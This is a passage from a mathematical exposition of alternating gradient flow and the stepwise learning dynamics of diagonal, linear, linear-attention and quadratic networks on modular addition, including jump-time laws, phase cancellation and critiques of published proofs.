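We divide both time and G_i by log(1/α) and call the rescaled total z_i. For small α and non-zero z_i, the size of β_i is about ½α^(2−2|z_i|). As α goes to zero, this tends to zero if |z_i| < 1 and to infinity if |z_i| > 1. The coefficients stay bounded, so |z_i| cannot exceed 1 in the limit. A coefficient can therefore be non-zero in the limit only if z_i is 1 or −1, and it then has the same sign as z_i.

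These facts determine the whole path. On a plateau, each z_i moves at the constant speed g_i, and the first dormant one to reach 1 or −1 activates. The loss drop that follows takes no accelerated time, so no z_i moves during it, and no active coefficient can change sign. The drop therefore ends at the lowest squared loss that these sign constraints allow. Finding this minimum is a convex problem, with a unique solution if the features have no accidental linear relations.

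An example adapted from Pesme and Flammarion has two correlated features and the loss ½(β − β*)ᵀA(β − β*). The matrix A has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and the correct coefficients are β* = (−0.2, 2).

| Accelerated time | β | g | z at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.16) | (1, 0.8) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.7 | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.12) | (1, 1) | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | (−0.12, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0.012 |
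| after 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

The network first learns coefficient 1 with the wrong sign, because feature 1 is correlated with the much larger contribution of feature 2. Once coefficient 2 activates, coefficient 1 falls back to zero and is dormant again. Its total must then move from 1 to −1 before the coefficient can become negative, which is why the third plateau is by far the longest.

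AGF gives the same sequence. The solution above implies ‖θ_i‖² = 2α² cosh(2G_i), so a neuron's accumulated utility is ½ log cosh(2G_i). Since log cosh x differs from |x| by less than log 2, the accumulated utility divided by log(1/α) tends to |z_i|. In this limit, a neuron reaches the AGF threshold exactly when z_i reaches 1 or −1, and cost minimization solves the same constrained problem. Kunin and colleagues conclude that the saddles and jump times of AGF converge to those of Pesme and Flammarion, and therefore to those of gradient flow.

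Pesme and Flammarion prove convergence on any bounded interval of accelerated time that avoids the jumps, but they give no rate. In their experiments, the convergence rate degrades quickly after each saddle, so it isn't clear how small α has to be in practice.

Their result also shows that a feature with a smaller current g_i can activate before the feature with the largest, if its total grew during earlier plateaus. This contradicts the common belief that training leaves each saddle along the direction in which the loss curves downward most steeply, which here would always activate the feature with the largest current g_i. Following that rule can also lead to the wrong solution, whereas gradient flow reaches the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. If the features are nearly uncorrelated and the correct coefficients are well separated, these complications disappear and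 coefficient i activates at a time of about 1/|β*_i|, so the largest coefficients in absolute value activate first.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, extend the theorem to products of three or more numbers and to a wider class of two-layer diagonal models. With three numbers per coefficient, κ is 3 and the wait grows like 1/α. They describe the wait as a distance, which depends on the neuron's starting weights, divided by a speed, |g_i|. If a neuron's three weights start equal, for example, the distance is inversely proportional to their size. In the example above, feature 2 would then activate before feature 1 if its weights started more than 25% larger than feature 1's. Training therefore still alternates between selecting a neuron and refitting the active ones when κ = 3, but the order of activation depends on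 the starting weights as well as the data.

The proof by Zhao and colleagues still requires each neuron to move along a single curve. A quadratic neuron for modular addition has three weight vectors that can turn in many directions, so the proof does not apply to it.

### Linear networks and linear attention

For fully connected linear networks, Kunin and colleagues offer a conjecture rather than a theorem. They split the network's linear map into perpendicular rank-one pieces and treat each piece as a neuron. They don't use the hidden neurons themselves because one can mix those with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the network's output. Utility maximization aligns the dormant pieces with the singular vectors of the loss gradient, and a piece with singular value σ has a maximal utility of σ/2. Cost minimization then finds the best fit of the current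 rank, using a closed formula known from statistics. The procedure coincides with the greedy low-rank learning of Li and colleagues.

Because κ = 2, alignment takes no accelerated time in the limit, and each piece accumulates utility at the rate σ. For whitened inputs and modes of strength 4 and 1, the strong mode activates at accelerated time 1/4. By then the weak mode has accumulated 1/4 of the utility it needs. It accumulates the remaining 3/4 at rate 1, so it activates at time 1. In general, mode i activates at 1/σ_i, which matches the times Gidel and colleagues derived. The times also match for inputs that are not whitened, as long as the input covariance shares its directions with the input-output correlations.

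If the directions differ, fitting one piece changes both the singular values and the singular vectors of what remains. Kunin and colleagues conjecture that gradient flow still learns one rank at a time (Conjecture 4.1), and they give explicit loss levels and jump times. Their argument assumes that the dormant pieces keep their order from one plateau to the next. A classical theorem controls how the singular values shift, but a proof would also need to control how the singular vectors turn. Their evidence is a simulation with Gaussian inputs and a random linear target, in which the predictions fit the learned singular values well whether or not the directions were shared.

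AGF also covers a small relative of the transformer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, study networks that receive N examples (x_n, y_n) of a linear rule and a new input x, and must predict the new y. Each sequence follows a different rule, so the network has to infer it from the examples. Linear attention does this with several heads, each of which computes

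V · (Σ y_n x_n)ᵀK · Qᵀx,

where V is a trained number and K and Q are trained vectors, the key and the query. The head correlates the outputs y_n with the inputs along the direction K, and multiplies the result by the component of the new input along Q. Its output contains three trained factors, so a head acts like a neuron with κ = 3.

Zhang and colleagues found that the loss falls in steps, one for each principal component of the inputs (an eigenvector of their covariance matrix), starting with the one with the largest variance. When a single matrix replaces the product of K and Q, however, the model has κ = 2 and is equivalent to a linear network with a single output, which has only one mode to learn and whose loss drops only once.

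In AGF, a dormant head's utility is highest when K and Q both lie along the strongest component that no active head has learned. For a component of variance λ, the maximum utility is Nλ²/(3√3). The bound on the jump time is √3/(Nλ²‖θ‖), where ‖θ‖ is the largest norm among the dormant heads when the plateau begins. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation with variances 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and 31 examples per sequence. The loss after the four drops should be 64%, 38%, 21% and 14% of its starting value, according to the formula of Kunin and colleagues. For heads of equal norm, the bound is 16 times as long for the weakest component as for the strongest.

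The order of the components and the loss levels match those found by Zhang and colleagues, but the support is weaker than for diagonal networks. AGF gives only lower bounds on the jump times, and finding the actual times requires running it numerically. Zhang and colleagues reduce training to simple equations by assuming a particular form for the weights, and they check the result against simulations.

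Whether AGF converges to gradient flow in general remains open. In NeurIPS slides, Kunin (2025) calls it "an ansatz for gradient flow", meaning an educated guess at the form of the solution, and lists a proof for a whole class of problems as future work. Kunin and colleagues take some encouragement from a theorem by Yuri Bakhtin, which shows that smooth systems that start at a critical point and receive random noise jump from one critical point to another in the limit as the noise vanishes. But in gradient flow only the starting weights are random, and they also determine how the flow approaches every later saddle, so the theorem does not settle the question.

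## The plateau: how a neuron settles on one frequency

In modular addition, the utility of a dormant neuron splits into terms, one for each frequency in the encoding vector. Kunin and colleagues derive these terms and use them to predict which frequency the neuron adopts while the loss is flat and how long the plateau must last.

### From the quadratic neuron to a sum over frequencies

At the start of training the residual is the whole target, so a neuron with weights u, v and w has the utility

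U = (1/p²) Σ (⟨u, a·x⟩ + ⟨v, b·x⟩)² ⟨w, (a + b)·x⟩, summed over all pairs a, b.

The first term of the expanded square, ⟨u, a·x⟩², does not depend on b. For any fixed a, the targets (a + b)·x add up to zero over all b because x is centred, so this term contributes nothing. Neither does ⟨v, b·x⟩², by the same argument with a and b exchanged. Only the cross term remains:

U = (2/p²) Σ ⟨u, a·x⟩ ⟨v, b·x⟩ ⟨w, (a + b)·x⟩.

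The squared terms are still present in the neuron's output, but they hardly affect the loss until the neuron is large.

The next step is to write each inner product in terms of Fourier coefficients. Shifting x by a places multiplies x̂[k] by e^(−2πika/p), so

⟨u, a·x⟩ = (1/p) Σ û[k] conj(x̂[k]) e^(2πika/p), summed over k,

where conj is the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the phase. The other two inner products have the same form. Multiplying the three together gives a triple sum over frequencies, but summing over all a and b cancels every term in which the three frequencies differ. What survives is

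U = (2/p³) Σ |x̂[k]|² û[k] v̂[k] conj(ŵ[k] x̂[k]), summed over k = 1, …, p − 1.

The terms at k and p − k are conjugates of each other, so together they give a real number. Let A_u, A_v and A_w be the lengths of the frequency-k parts of u, v and w, and let s_u, s_v, s_w and s_x be the phases of the three weight vectors and of x at that frequency. For odd p, the utility is then

U = Σ g_k A_u A_v A_w cos δ, summed over k = 1, …, (p − 1)/2,

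with g_k = √2 |x̂[k]|³ / p^(3/2) and δ = s_u + s_v − s_w − s_x.

The lengths and δ vary with frequency. The cube in g_k arises because x enters three times, once in each input and once in the target.

### Why one frequency is better than a mixture

Kunin and colleagues ask which weights of total length 1 have the highest utility. The phases do not affect the length, so the best choice is δ = 0 at every frequency. Within one frequency, a product of three lengths with a fixed sum of squares is largest when the lengths are equal. If frequency k receives a share q_k of the squared norm, its best contribution is therefore

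U*_k q_k^(3/2), where U*_k = √(2/(27p³)) |x̂[k]|³.

The shares add up to 1. For any share q strictly between 0 and 1, q^(3/2) is smaller than q, so a frequency with only part of the squared norm yields less than a proportional part of its maximum utility. For example, half the squared norm yields only 35% of the utility that all of it would. The total is therefore at most the largest U*_k, and it reaches that value only if a single frequency has all of the norm. Marchetti and colleagues use the same reduction for any finite group and for sequences of more than two elements.

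In the experiment with p = 20 and coefficients of size 10, 5 and 2.5, the three frequencies have maximal utilities of about 3.04, 0.38 and 0.048, a ratio of 64:8:1. The table shows the utility as the squared norm moves from the second frequency to the first, in multiples of the second frequency's maximum.

| Share on the stronger frequency | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
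| Contribution of the stronger | 0 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 2.83 | 6.83 | 8 |
| Contribution of the weaker | 1 | 0.985 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total utility | 1 | 0.993 | 1.11 | 3.18 | 6.86 | 8 |

An even split between the two frequencies reaches 3.18, well below 4.5, the midpoint of the values each frequency reaches alone. If the two frequencies were equally strong, an even split would reach only 71% of what either could reach alone.

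### The theorem and its phase condition

Theorem 5.1 of Kunin and colleagues describes the best weights in full. Let ξ be the frequency with the largest |x̂[ξ]|. The unit vectors that maximize the utility are

u[a] = A cos(2πξa/p + s_u), v[b] = A cos(2πξb/p + s_v), w[c] = A cos(2πξc/p + s_w),

with A = √(2/(3p)) and s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x, up to whole turns. Their utility is √(2/(27p³)) |x̂[ξ]|³. The theorem adds that the utility has no other local maxima.

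The phase condition requires the neuron's useful output to line up with the target. The inner products ⟨u, a·x⟩ and ⟨v, b·x⟩ are cosines with phases s_u − s_x and s_v − s_x. Their product contains a cosine of a + b with phase s_u + s_v − 2s_x. The inner product of w with the target is also a cosine of a + b, with phase s_w − s_x. These two cosines of a + b coincide if their phases are equal, so the condition is s_u + s_v − 2s_x = s_w − s_x.

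For a one-hot vector with its 1 in position 0, s_x is zero and the condition reduces to Gromov's condition that the input phases add up to the output phase. For a general encoding vector, the output phase must equal the sum of the input phases minus the phase of x. In the six-point example from the beginning, x had phase −120° at frequency 2, so a neuron at that frequency with input phases of 30° and 50° would need an output phase of 200°.

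The condition fixes only one combination of the three phases. All pairs of input phases give the same utility, so neurons at the same frequency can keep different phases. In the trained network with p = 20, the 18 neurons fell into groups by frequency, and the phases within each group were spread out.

Even values of p need a small correction. The frequency k = p/2 has one coefficient instead of a pair, and a cosine at that frequency uses its norm more efficiently. By Marchetti and colleagues' general formula, this multiplies the maximal utility by √2, so frequency p/2 gives the highest utility even if its coefficient is up to 11% smaller than the largest.

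### Weaker frequencies are local maxima too

If the utility had no local maxima other than those at the dominant frequency, a neuron's choice of frequency would not depend on its starting weights. Gradient ascent on a smooth function like this one reaches a local maximum from almost every starting point, and the rare exceptions end at a saddle. Kunin and colleagues therefore conclude that almost every neuron converges to the dominant frequency.

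But the claim is false if x contains more than one frequency, and the table above has a counterexample. Moving 1% of the squared norm from the weaker frequency to the stronger one lowers the utility from 1 to 0.993. The utility keeps falling until the stronger frequency has about 1.5% of the squared norm, then begins to rise. A neuron that starts close enough to the weaker frequency therefore returns to it.

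The same happens for any two strengths. Taking a small share q away from a frequency lowers the utility by an amount proportional to q, while giving it to another frequency raises the utility by an amount proportional to q^(3/2), which is much smaller for small q. So every frequency present in x gives a local maximum. In their proof, Kunin and colleagues describe the opposite as easily seen and give no calculation for this step. In their later theorem, Marchetti and colleagues claim only that the dominant component gives the highest utility, and the counterexample does not affect that.

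Results on related functions agree with the calculation. Tensor decompositions deal with sums of products like this one. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* (2012) proves that a sum of cubes of perpendicular components, with positive strengths, has an isolated local maximum at every component. For a sum of squares, the matrix case, only the strongest component is a local maximum. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) also finds several disconnected local maxima for a related energy function in group arithmetic with the square activation.

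The order of learning therefore needs another explanation, and the equations for a dormant neuron supply one.

### A race between frequencies

Each term of the utility involves the weights at one frequency only. While a neuron is dormant, its parts at different frequencies therefore grow independently of one another. At frequency k, gradient flow gives

dA_u/dt = g_k A_v A_w cos δ,

with matching equations for A_v and A_w, and

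dδ/dt = −g_k sin δ (A_v A_w/A_u + A_u A_w/A_v + A_u A_v/A_w).

The second equation moves δ towards zero from any starting value except exactly 180°. If δ starts beyond 90°, its cosine is negative, so the lengths shrink until δ falls below 90° and then grow. For three equal lengths, the part takes 21% longer to grow when δ starts at 90° than when it starts at zero, and about twice as long when δ starts at 150°.

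If the lengths all equal r and the phases are aligned, the equations reduce to dr/dt = g_k r², and the solution is

1/r(t) = 1/r(0) − g_k t.

The length grows slowly at first and then rises sharply at time 1/(g_k r(0)). Within a neuron, the frequency with the largest product g_k r(0) rises first, and by then it makes up almost all of the neuron. A frequency with a small g_k can therefore dominate if its initial length r(0) is large enough.

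For p = 20 and coefficients 10 and 5, g_k is 15.8 at frequency 1 and 1.98 at frequency 3. The table tracks two neurons that differ only in their starting length at frequency 3.

| Time | 0 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron, frequency 1 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.0048 | 0.019 |
| First neuron, frequency 3 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Second neuron, frequency 1 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0027 | 0.0048 | active |
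| Second neuron, frequency 3 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.048 | 0.85 | active |

The second neuron settles on the weaker frequency because that frequency's tenfold lead at the start outweighs the eightfold difference in g_k. *Tensor decompositions for learning latent variable models* proves a similar rule for an iterative algorithm, which converges to the component with the largest product of strength and initial overlap. When one-hot inputs make all frequencies equally strong, the outcome depends only on the initialization, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* finds that the frequency a neuron settles on depends on initial magnitude and phase.

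Smaller starting weights do not remove this dependence. Shrinking all of a neuron's weights by the same factor shrinks every product g_k r(0) by that factor, so the neuron settles on the same frequency but takes longer to do so.

However, the network has many neurons, and the first frequency to appear in the output is the one that wins across all of them. With coefficients of 10 and 5, frequency 3 would come first only if its best start in any neuron were about eight times as good as the best start for frequency 1. That is unlikely with random weights, so the observed order of 1, 3, 5 is expected. With coefficients of 10 and 9, g_k differs by only 37%, so a modest advantage at the start could reverse the order. Adding neurons should make a reversal rarer, because the best starts at different frequencies become more alike.

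### The cubic law for jump times

For κ = 3 and a small starting norm ‖θ‖, the general lower bound on the jump time is about 1/(3U*‖θ‖). Inserting the maximum from Theorem 5.1 gives

wait ≥ √(3/2) · p^(3/2) / (|x̂[ξ]|³ ‖θ‖).

Halving a coefficient therefore multiplies the bound by eight. For p = 20 and a starting norm of 0.01, a coefficient of 10 gives a bound of 11, a coefficient of 5 gives 88, and a coefficient of 2.5 gives 701.

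If the coefficients stay the same, the bound also grows in proportion to p^(3/2). But a wave of fixed height has a coefficient proportional to p, and the bound is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient. Doubling p while keeping the heights of the waves therefore shortens the bound by a factor of about 2.8.

Kunin and colleagues turn the bound into an estimate of the actual wait by assuming instant alignment, meaning that the neuron has its maximal utility from the start of the plateau. This assumption does not hold for κ = 3, however small the starting weights are.

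An example with p = 20 shows how much the assumption matters. The neuron starts with aligned phases and its squared norm spread evenly over all frequencies, so frequency 1 has a tenth of the squared norm. If the length at frequency 1 is 0.001, as in the table above, the neuron becomes active at about t = 63, whereas the bound gives 20. The neuron does most of its aligning shortly before it becomes active. Frequency 1 holds only about 45% of the squared norm at t = 40, but 98% at t = 60.

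For an even start like this one, the wait is √(p/2) times the bound, a factor of 3.2 for p = 20 and 7.5 for p = 113. The wait is longer when the phases are poorly aligned and shorter when the start is favorable.

The cubic law holds even if the phases take time to align. In the equations for a dormant neuron, |x̂[k]| appears only through g_k, which multiplies the speed of every change at frequency k, including phase rotation. Two frequencies with equally good initial conditions therefore follow the same course at different speeds, and their jump times, measured from the start of training, are inversely proportional to |x̂[k]|³.

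### Why the plateaus need not keep the ratio

The lengths of the plateaus follow a different pattern, because a dormant neuron keeps growing during earlier plateaus. Once the network has fitted a frequency, its term disappears from the utility and the other terms stay the same. The dormant neuron's components at the remaining frequencies therefore keep growing from the sizes they have already reached.

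Suppose each frequency has an equally good start in some neuron that is still dormant when that frequency is next to be learned. For coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5, the jump times are in the ratio 1 : 8 : 64, so the plateaus before these jumps have lengths in the ratio 1 : 7 : 56. By the first jump, the part at frequency 3 has grown by only 14%, so the ratio is still close to eight.

With coefficients of 10 and 9, the change is much larger. The second jump comes at 1.37 times the time of the first, so the second plateau is 0.37 times as long as the first. Applying the cubic law to each plateau separately would instead make the second plateau 37% longer than the first.

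Kunin and colleagues allow for this growth by restarting the bound at an earlier jump and using the largest norm among the neurons dormant at that moment. If that norm has grown fourfold, the eightfold increase from halving a coefficient shrinks to a factor of two. This version can be very loose because the norm also includes growth at the frequency just learned, which doesn't help the network learn the next one.

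For p = 20, they ran AGF numerically from the same starting weights as gradient descent, and the two sets of curves agree closely. This agreement supports AGF as an approximation. It does not test the formula directly and provides little evidence about the bound, because the numerical version tracks how each neuron turns, while the bound ignores turning.

Marchetti and colleagues ensure instant alignment by giving each neuron its own learning rate, which for two inputs is inversely proportional to the neuron's norm, and multiplying that rate by log(1/α). Each neuron's norm then grows exponentially, as it does for κ = 2, and the share of the plateau it needs to settle on a direction goes to zero as α does. Neurons on a stronger frequency grow at a faster exponential rate, so they eventually overtake neurons that started with a norm larger by any fixed factor. The frequencies should then appear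 in order of |x̂[k]|, provided that at least one dormant neuron settles on the strongest frequency still unlearned. Ordinary gradient flow uses the same learning rate for all neurons, so the order still depends partly on the random start.

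## The drop: how a group of neurons fits a frequency and leaves the rest

Once an aligned neuron's norm approaches 1, its unwanted terms matter a great deal because they make up most of its output. How far the loss drops depends on how well several neurons of the same frequency cancel these terms.

### The output of one neuron

Take a neuron whose u, v and w are cosines of frequency ξ with equal height A and phases s_u, s_v and s_w. Its output at position c is

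A³ |x̂[ξ]|² (cos α + cos β)² cos γ,

with α = 2πξa/p + s_u − s_x, β = 2πξb/p + s_v − s_x and γ = 2πξc/p + s_w. Multiplying out (cos α + cos β)² cos γ gives nine cosines:

cos γ
+ ¼ [cos(2α + γ) + cos(2α − γ) + cos(2β + γ) + cos(2β − γ)]
+ ½ [cos(α + β + γ) + cos(α − β + γ) + cos(α − β − γ)]
+ ½ cos(α + β − γ).

The correct answer at this frequency is a cosine of 2πξ(a + b − c)/p − s_x. Only the last of the nine terms depends on a, b and c in this way, and it is in phase with the target if the neuron satisfies the phase condition s_u + s_v = s_w + s_x. The other eight terms are unwanted, and the largest of them, cos γ, does not depend on the inputs.

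Averaged over all a, b and c, the product of any two different cosines here is zero, so their mean squares add. (Frequencies p/4 and p/2 are exceptions, because some of the terms coincide.) The wanted term makes up 1/9 of the total and cos γ makes up 4/9. Whatever the neuron's size, the mean square of its unwanted terms is eight times that of the wanted term. The loss is lowest when the wanted term reaches a ninth of its proper height, which removes a ninth of the loss that the frequency causes. In the experiment with p = 20, frequency 1 accounts for 5 of the initial loss of 6.56, and one aligned neuron can lower the total only to 6.01.

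### Cancellation by phases

Every neuron at frequency ξ produces the same nine kinds of cosine, with phases that depend on s_u, s_v and s_w. The phase condition puts the wanted terms of all the neurons in step, so they add up. The phases of the unwanted terms are other combinations, such as 2s_u − s_w, and can differ from neuron to neuron. Kunin and colleagues give a choice of phases for which all eight kinds cancel. For six neurons and s_x = 0 it is:

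| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s_u | 0° | 120° | 60° | 180° | 120° | 240° |
| s_v | 0° | 300° | 60° | 0° | 120° | 60° |
| s_w | 0° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 240° | 300° |
| Phase of the wanted term, α + β − γ | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| Phase of 2α − γ | 0° | 180° | 0° | 180° | 0° | 180° |
| Phase of α + β + γ | 0° | 120° | 240° | 0° | 120° | 240° |

The construction needs at least six neurons. With N neurons, it spaces the output phases s_w evenly, in steps of 360°/N, and advances the difference s_u − s_v by m such steps from one neuron to the next. The phases of the eight unwanted terms then advance by 1, 2, m, −m, m + 1, m − 1, 2 + m and 2 − m steps. A term cancels unless its number of steps is a multiple of N, so m must not leave a remainder of 0, ±1 or ±2 when divided by N. With five or fewer neurons, every integer m leaves one of these remainders.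 With six, m = 3 works, and s_u − s_v alternates between 0° and 180°.

Smaller groups can still cancel some of the terms. For neurons of equal size with evenly spaced output phases, the best results are:

| Neurons at frequency 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the frequency's loss removed | 11% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 80% | 100% |
| Total loss for p = 20 | 6.01 | 4.90 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 2.56 | 1.56 |

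A large group of neurons does not need such careful arrangement. If N neurons have independent, uniformly random input phases, the mean square of the unwanted terms is on average 8/N times that of the wanted one. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that random initialization does produce uniformly spread phases for mathematical groups in which the order of combining elements does not matter, such as addition modulo p. The paper describes the result as a majority vote, in which the neurons' outputs agree on the right answer and differ in their errors. With only six neurons, the average ratio is 8/6, so random phases are not enough and the neurons have to adjust their phases and sizes during the drop.

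### The lowest loss a group can reach

Theorem 5.2 of Kunin and colleagues covers N neurons aligned with frequency ξ, with any heights and phases. Let g be the height of their combined wanted term, as a fraction of the height in the target, and let M be the mean squared length of everything else they output. Because these parts are perpendicular, the loss is

L = ½‖x‖² − |x̂[ξ]|²/p + (1 − g)² |x̂[ξ]|²/p + ½M.

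The last two terms cannot be negative, so

L ≥ ½‖x‖² − |x̂[ξ]|²/p.

Equality holds only when g = 1 and M = 0, which any group of six or more neurons can achieve. The group's output at position c is then (2|x̂[ξ]|/p) cos(2πξ(c − a − b)/p + s_x), which is exactly the frequency-ξ wave in the correct answer.

Six equal neurons produce this fit when their cosines have height A, where A³ = 2/(3p|x̂[ξ]|). For p = 20 and coefficients |x̂[ξ]| of 10, 5 and 2.5, each neuron has a norm of 0.82, 1.03 and 1.30 respectively, close to the threshold of 1 at which AGF counts a neuron as active. Weaker frequencies need slightly larger neurons because their inputs are weaker.

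The theorem also gives the new utility for the neurons that are still dormant. The residual is now the target without its frequency-ξ wave. Utility is linear in the residual, and its term for frequency k involves only the frequency-k part of the residual, so the new utility is the old sum without the term for ξ.

### Why later groups leave earlier ones alone

A neuron's output is always a multiple of its vector w. Cosines of different frequencies are perpendicular, so a group at one frequency can change the error only at that frequency. The loss is then a sum of separate losses, one per frequency, and each group's gradient depends only on the loss at its own frequency.

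When a second group activates, the first is already at the minimum of its own loss, so its gradient stays zero and its weights do not move. In the diagonal network with correlated features, by contrast, fitting coefficient 2 drove coefficient 1 back to zero.

The second group leaves behind a residual and a utility of the same form, now without two frequencies, and the argument repeats. This completes the induction. If ξ₁, ξ₂, … are the frequencies in the order the network learns them, the loss after k of them is

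ℓ(k) = Σ |x̂[ξ_i]|²/p, summed over i > k.

A frequency's share of the loss grows with the square of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the drop a quarter as deep. It also makes the jump come about eight times as late. For even p, the frequency p/2 contributes only half as much to the loss.

### The experiment with p = 20

For the experiment of Kunin and colleagues, the formula predicts drops of 100/20, 25/20 and 6.25/20:

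| Frequencies learned | none | 1 | 1 and 3 | 1, 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted loss | 6.5625 | 1.5625 | 0.3125 | 0 |
| Share of the initial loss | 100% | 24% | 5% | 0% |

Kunin and colleagues plot the power of each frequency in the output, rather than the loss, for both gradient descent and AGF. According to the theory, the curves should rise to heights in the ratio 16:4:1. The network's outputs at four points in training reproduce x more and more accurately. In his slides, Kunin shows the training loss for the same experiment, again for both methods.

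Power at the right frequency only partly tests the loss levels, because the unwanted terms also have output frequency ξ. A group that had not cancelled them could output high power at frequency 1 and still leave the loss well above 1.5625. The phases within each frequency group of the trained network are spread out, as cancellation requires, which gives some further support.

An exact fit needs at least 16 of the experiment's 18 neurons to be in the right groups, which leaves little room for an uneven division. Six neurons per frequency would use all 18, but frequency 5 needs only four because it is p/4. Its angle advances by 90° from one number to the next, so a suitable input phase makes cos² α equal to ½ for every a, and the terms in 2α vanish without other neurons having to cancel them.

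### Does a group activate together?

The weakest premise is that a whole group of neurons activates at once, rather than one neuron per round. Kunin and colleagues call this a technical simplification.

Under the original rule, the first neuron to activate would remove only a ninth of its frequency's loss. The residual would then contain eight ninths of the wanted wave and the neuron's unwanted terms with their signs reversed. These terms change the utility of dormant neurons at the same frequency, but not at other frequencies. A copy of the active neuron now has zero utility, while a neuron with the opposite output phase and both input phases shifted by 90° has a utility a third higher than before. The residual therefore favours the neurons that would cancel the first one's errors.

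This makes it plausible that the network completes a group for one frequency before it starts learning a much weaker one. But it also predicts several small drops within each large one, and smaller starting weights don't merge them. For κ = 3, a neuron whose part at frequency ξ starts 20% shorter takes 25% longer to activate at the same utility, whatever the overall scale of the starting weights.

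The premise also leaves the size of the group open. In the p = 20 experiment, the growth rate g_k is eight times as large at frequency 1 as at frequency 3, so nearly all 18 neurons should turn towards frequency 1 at first. If they all activated together, none would remain for the other two frequencies, yet the trained network has neurons at all three. The most likely explanation is that some neurons activated first and fitted frequency 1, which removed its term from the utility, and the rest then turned towards other frequencies. Staggered activation may be part of the reason the experiment works.

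Kunin and colleagues state their result for networks with at least 3p neurons, which is six for each of the roughly p/2 frequencies. That is enough neurons in total, but the proof does not rule out the first group using more than its share.

Marchetti and colleagues make the same assumption, but it fits their version of gradient flow better. Their learning rates make all neurons on the same frequency reach norm 1 at the same accelerated time in the limit of vanishing weights. How well each frequency is fitted then depends on the neurons that have settled on it, and an exact fit needs at least six.

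Theorem 5.2 gives the lowest loss a large enough group of neurons can reach, but it does not prove that gradient flow reaches it, even if the whole group activates together. For example, six neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and together remove only a ninth of the frequency's loss. Random initialization avoids this case, but the proof does not rule out other bad local minima.

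### Do the neurons stay aligned?

Both the theorem and the orthogonality argument require each neuron to keep its single frequency during the drop. Kunin and colleagues claim to prove this but leave out most of the calculation. Their Theorem F.4 states that the gradient of the loss has no component along a cosine of any other frequency.

The claim holds for the output weights w, but it can fail for the input weights u at frequency 3ξ. With a single active neuron, the gradient for u involves the average of (cos α + cos β)³ multiplied by the input's component along the other cosine. Since cos³ α = ¾ cos α + ¼ cos 3α, this average can be nonzero when the other cosine has frequency 3ξ and x contains that frequency. The neuron's own unwanted terms then push u away from its frequency.

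The p = 20 experiment has this structure because it contains frequencies 1 and 3. With one-hot inputs and a prime p above 3, the push affects every frequency. It stops once the group fits exactly, because no error remains at the group's output frequency. The neurons in the experiment still ended up with clear dominant frequencies. So alignment looks like a good approximation rather than an exact law.

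Marchetti and colleagues, a team with the same lead authors as the earlier work, assume alignment and prove it only for a simplified network, which outputs the product of the two inputs' contributions without the squared terms. They conclude that in the full network, only the squared terms can push a neuron out of alignment. They also measured the share of each neuron's Fourier energy in its dominant component. With smaller starting weights, the energy was more concentrated in that component when the neurons activated, and it stayed approximately concentrated during the drops.

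### Too few neurons

Six is the smallest number of aligned neurons that can fit a frequency exactly, even with unequal sizes and phases, except at the special frequencies p/4 and p/2. At a given frequency, each of the two inputs is a point on a circle, with two coordinates. A neuron squares a linear combination of the four coordinates, so each component of the output is a quadratic form in them. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the 4 × 4 matrices of these forms for two perpendicular output directions. For an exact fit, the eigenvalues of Q₁⁻¹Q₂ are a pair of complex conjugates, each occurring twice.

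Suppose five neurons could fit the frequency. We can choose the first output direction perpendicular to the w of one of them, so that only the other four contribute to Q₁. Then Q₁⁻¹Q₂ is the sum of a matrix with four real eigenvalues and a matrix of rank one. Subtracting the rank-one matrix can remove only one copy of a repeated eigenvalue, so the repeated complex eigenvalue of Q₁⁻¹Q₂ would have to remain in the matrix whose eigenvalues are all real, which is impossible.

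Five neurons can still come arbitrarily close to an exact fit, but only with weights that grow without limit and nearly cancel one another. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would probably have trouble following such a path.

Marchetti and colleagues tested how width affects the final loss by training networks on centred one-hot inputs, with p from 2 to 22 and widths from 18 to 378. They counted a task as learned if the loss fell by 99.9% within a million steps, and otherwise stopped training there. For sums of two numbers, their construction needs 6⌊p/2⌋ neurons (rounding p/2 down), which is 18 for p = 7 and 66 for p = 22. The results agree with this scaling.

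Networks somewhat below the threshold often reached a low loss through partial solutions, and their training was often unstable. Marchetti and colleagues suggest a possible link to work by Martinelli and colleagues on pairs of neurons that together approximate a unit that multiplies two signals.

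## Where the comparison with linear networks holds and where it fails

A direct way to compare the two theories is to give a linear network the easier task of copying the shifted vector a·x from input to output. A linear map can do this, so the theory of linear networks applies, and the encoding vector x and the set of possible targets are the same as in modular addition.

### Copying and adding

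For the copying task, the input-output correlation matrix is the average of (a·x)(a·x)ᵀ over all a. Shifting x leaves this average unchanged, so its singular vectors are the cosines and sines of the discrete Fourier transform. The cosine and sine of frequency k have the same singular value, |x̂[k]|²/p. Zhang and colleagues, whose framework covers many kinds of network, show that directions with equal singular values grow together in a linear network. The linear network therefore also learns one frequency per step, with the cosine and sine modes learned together.

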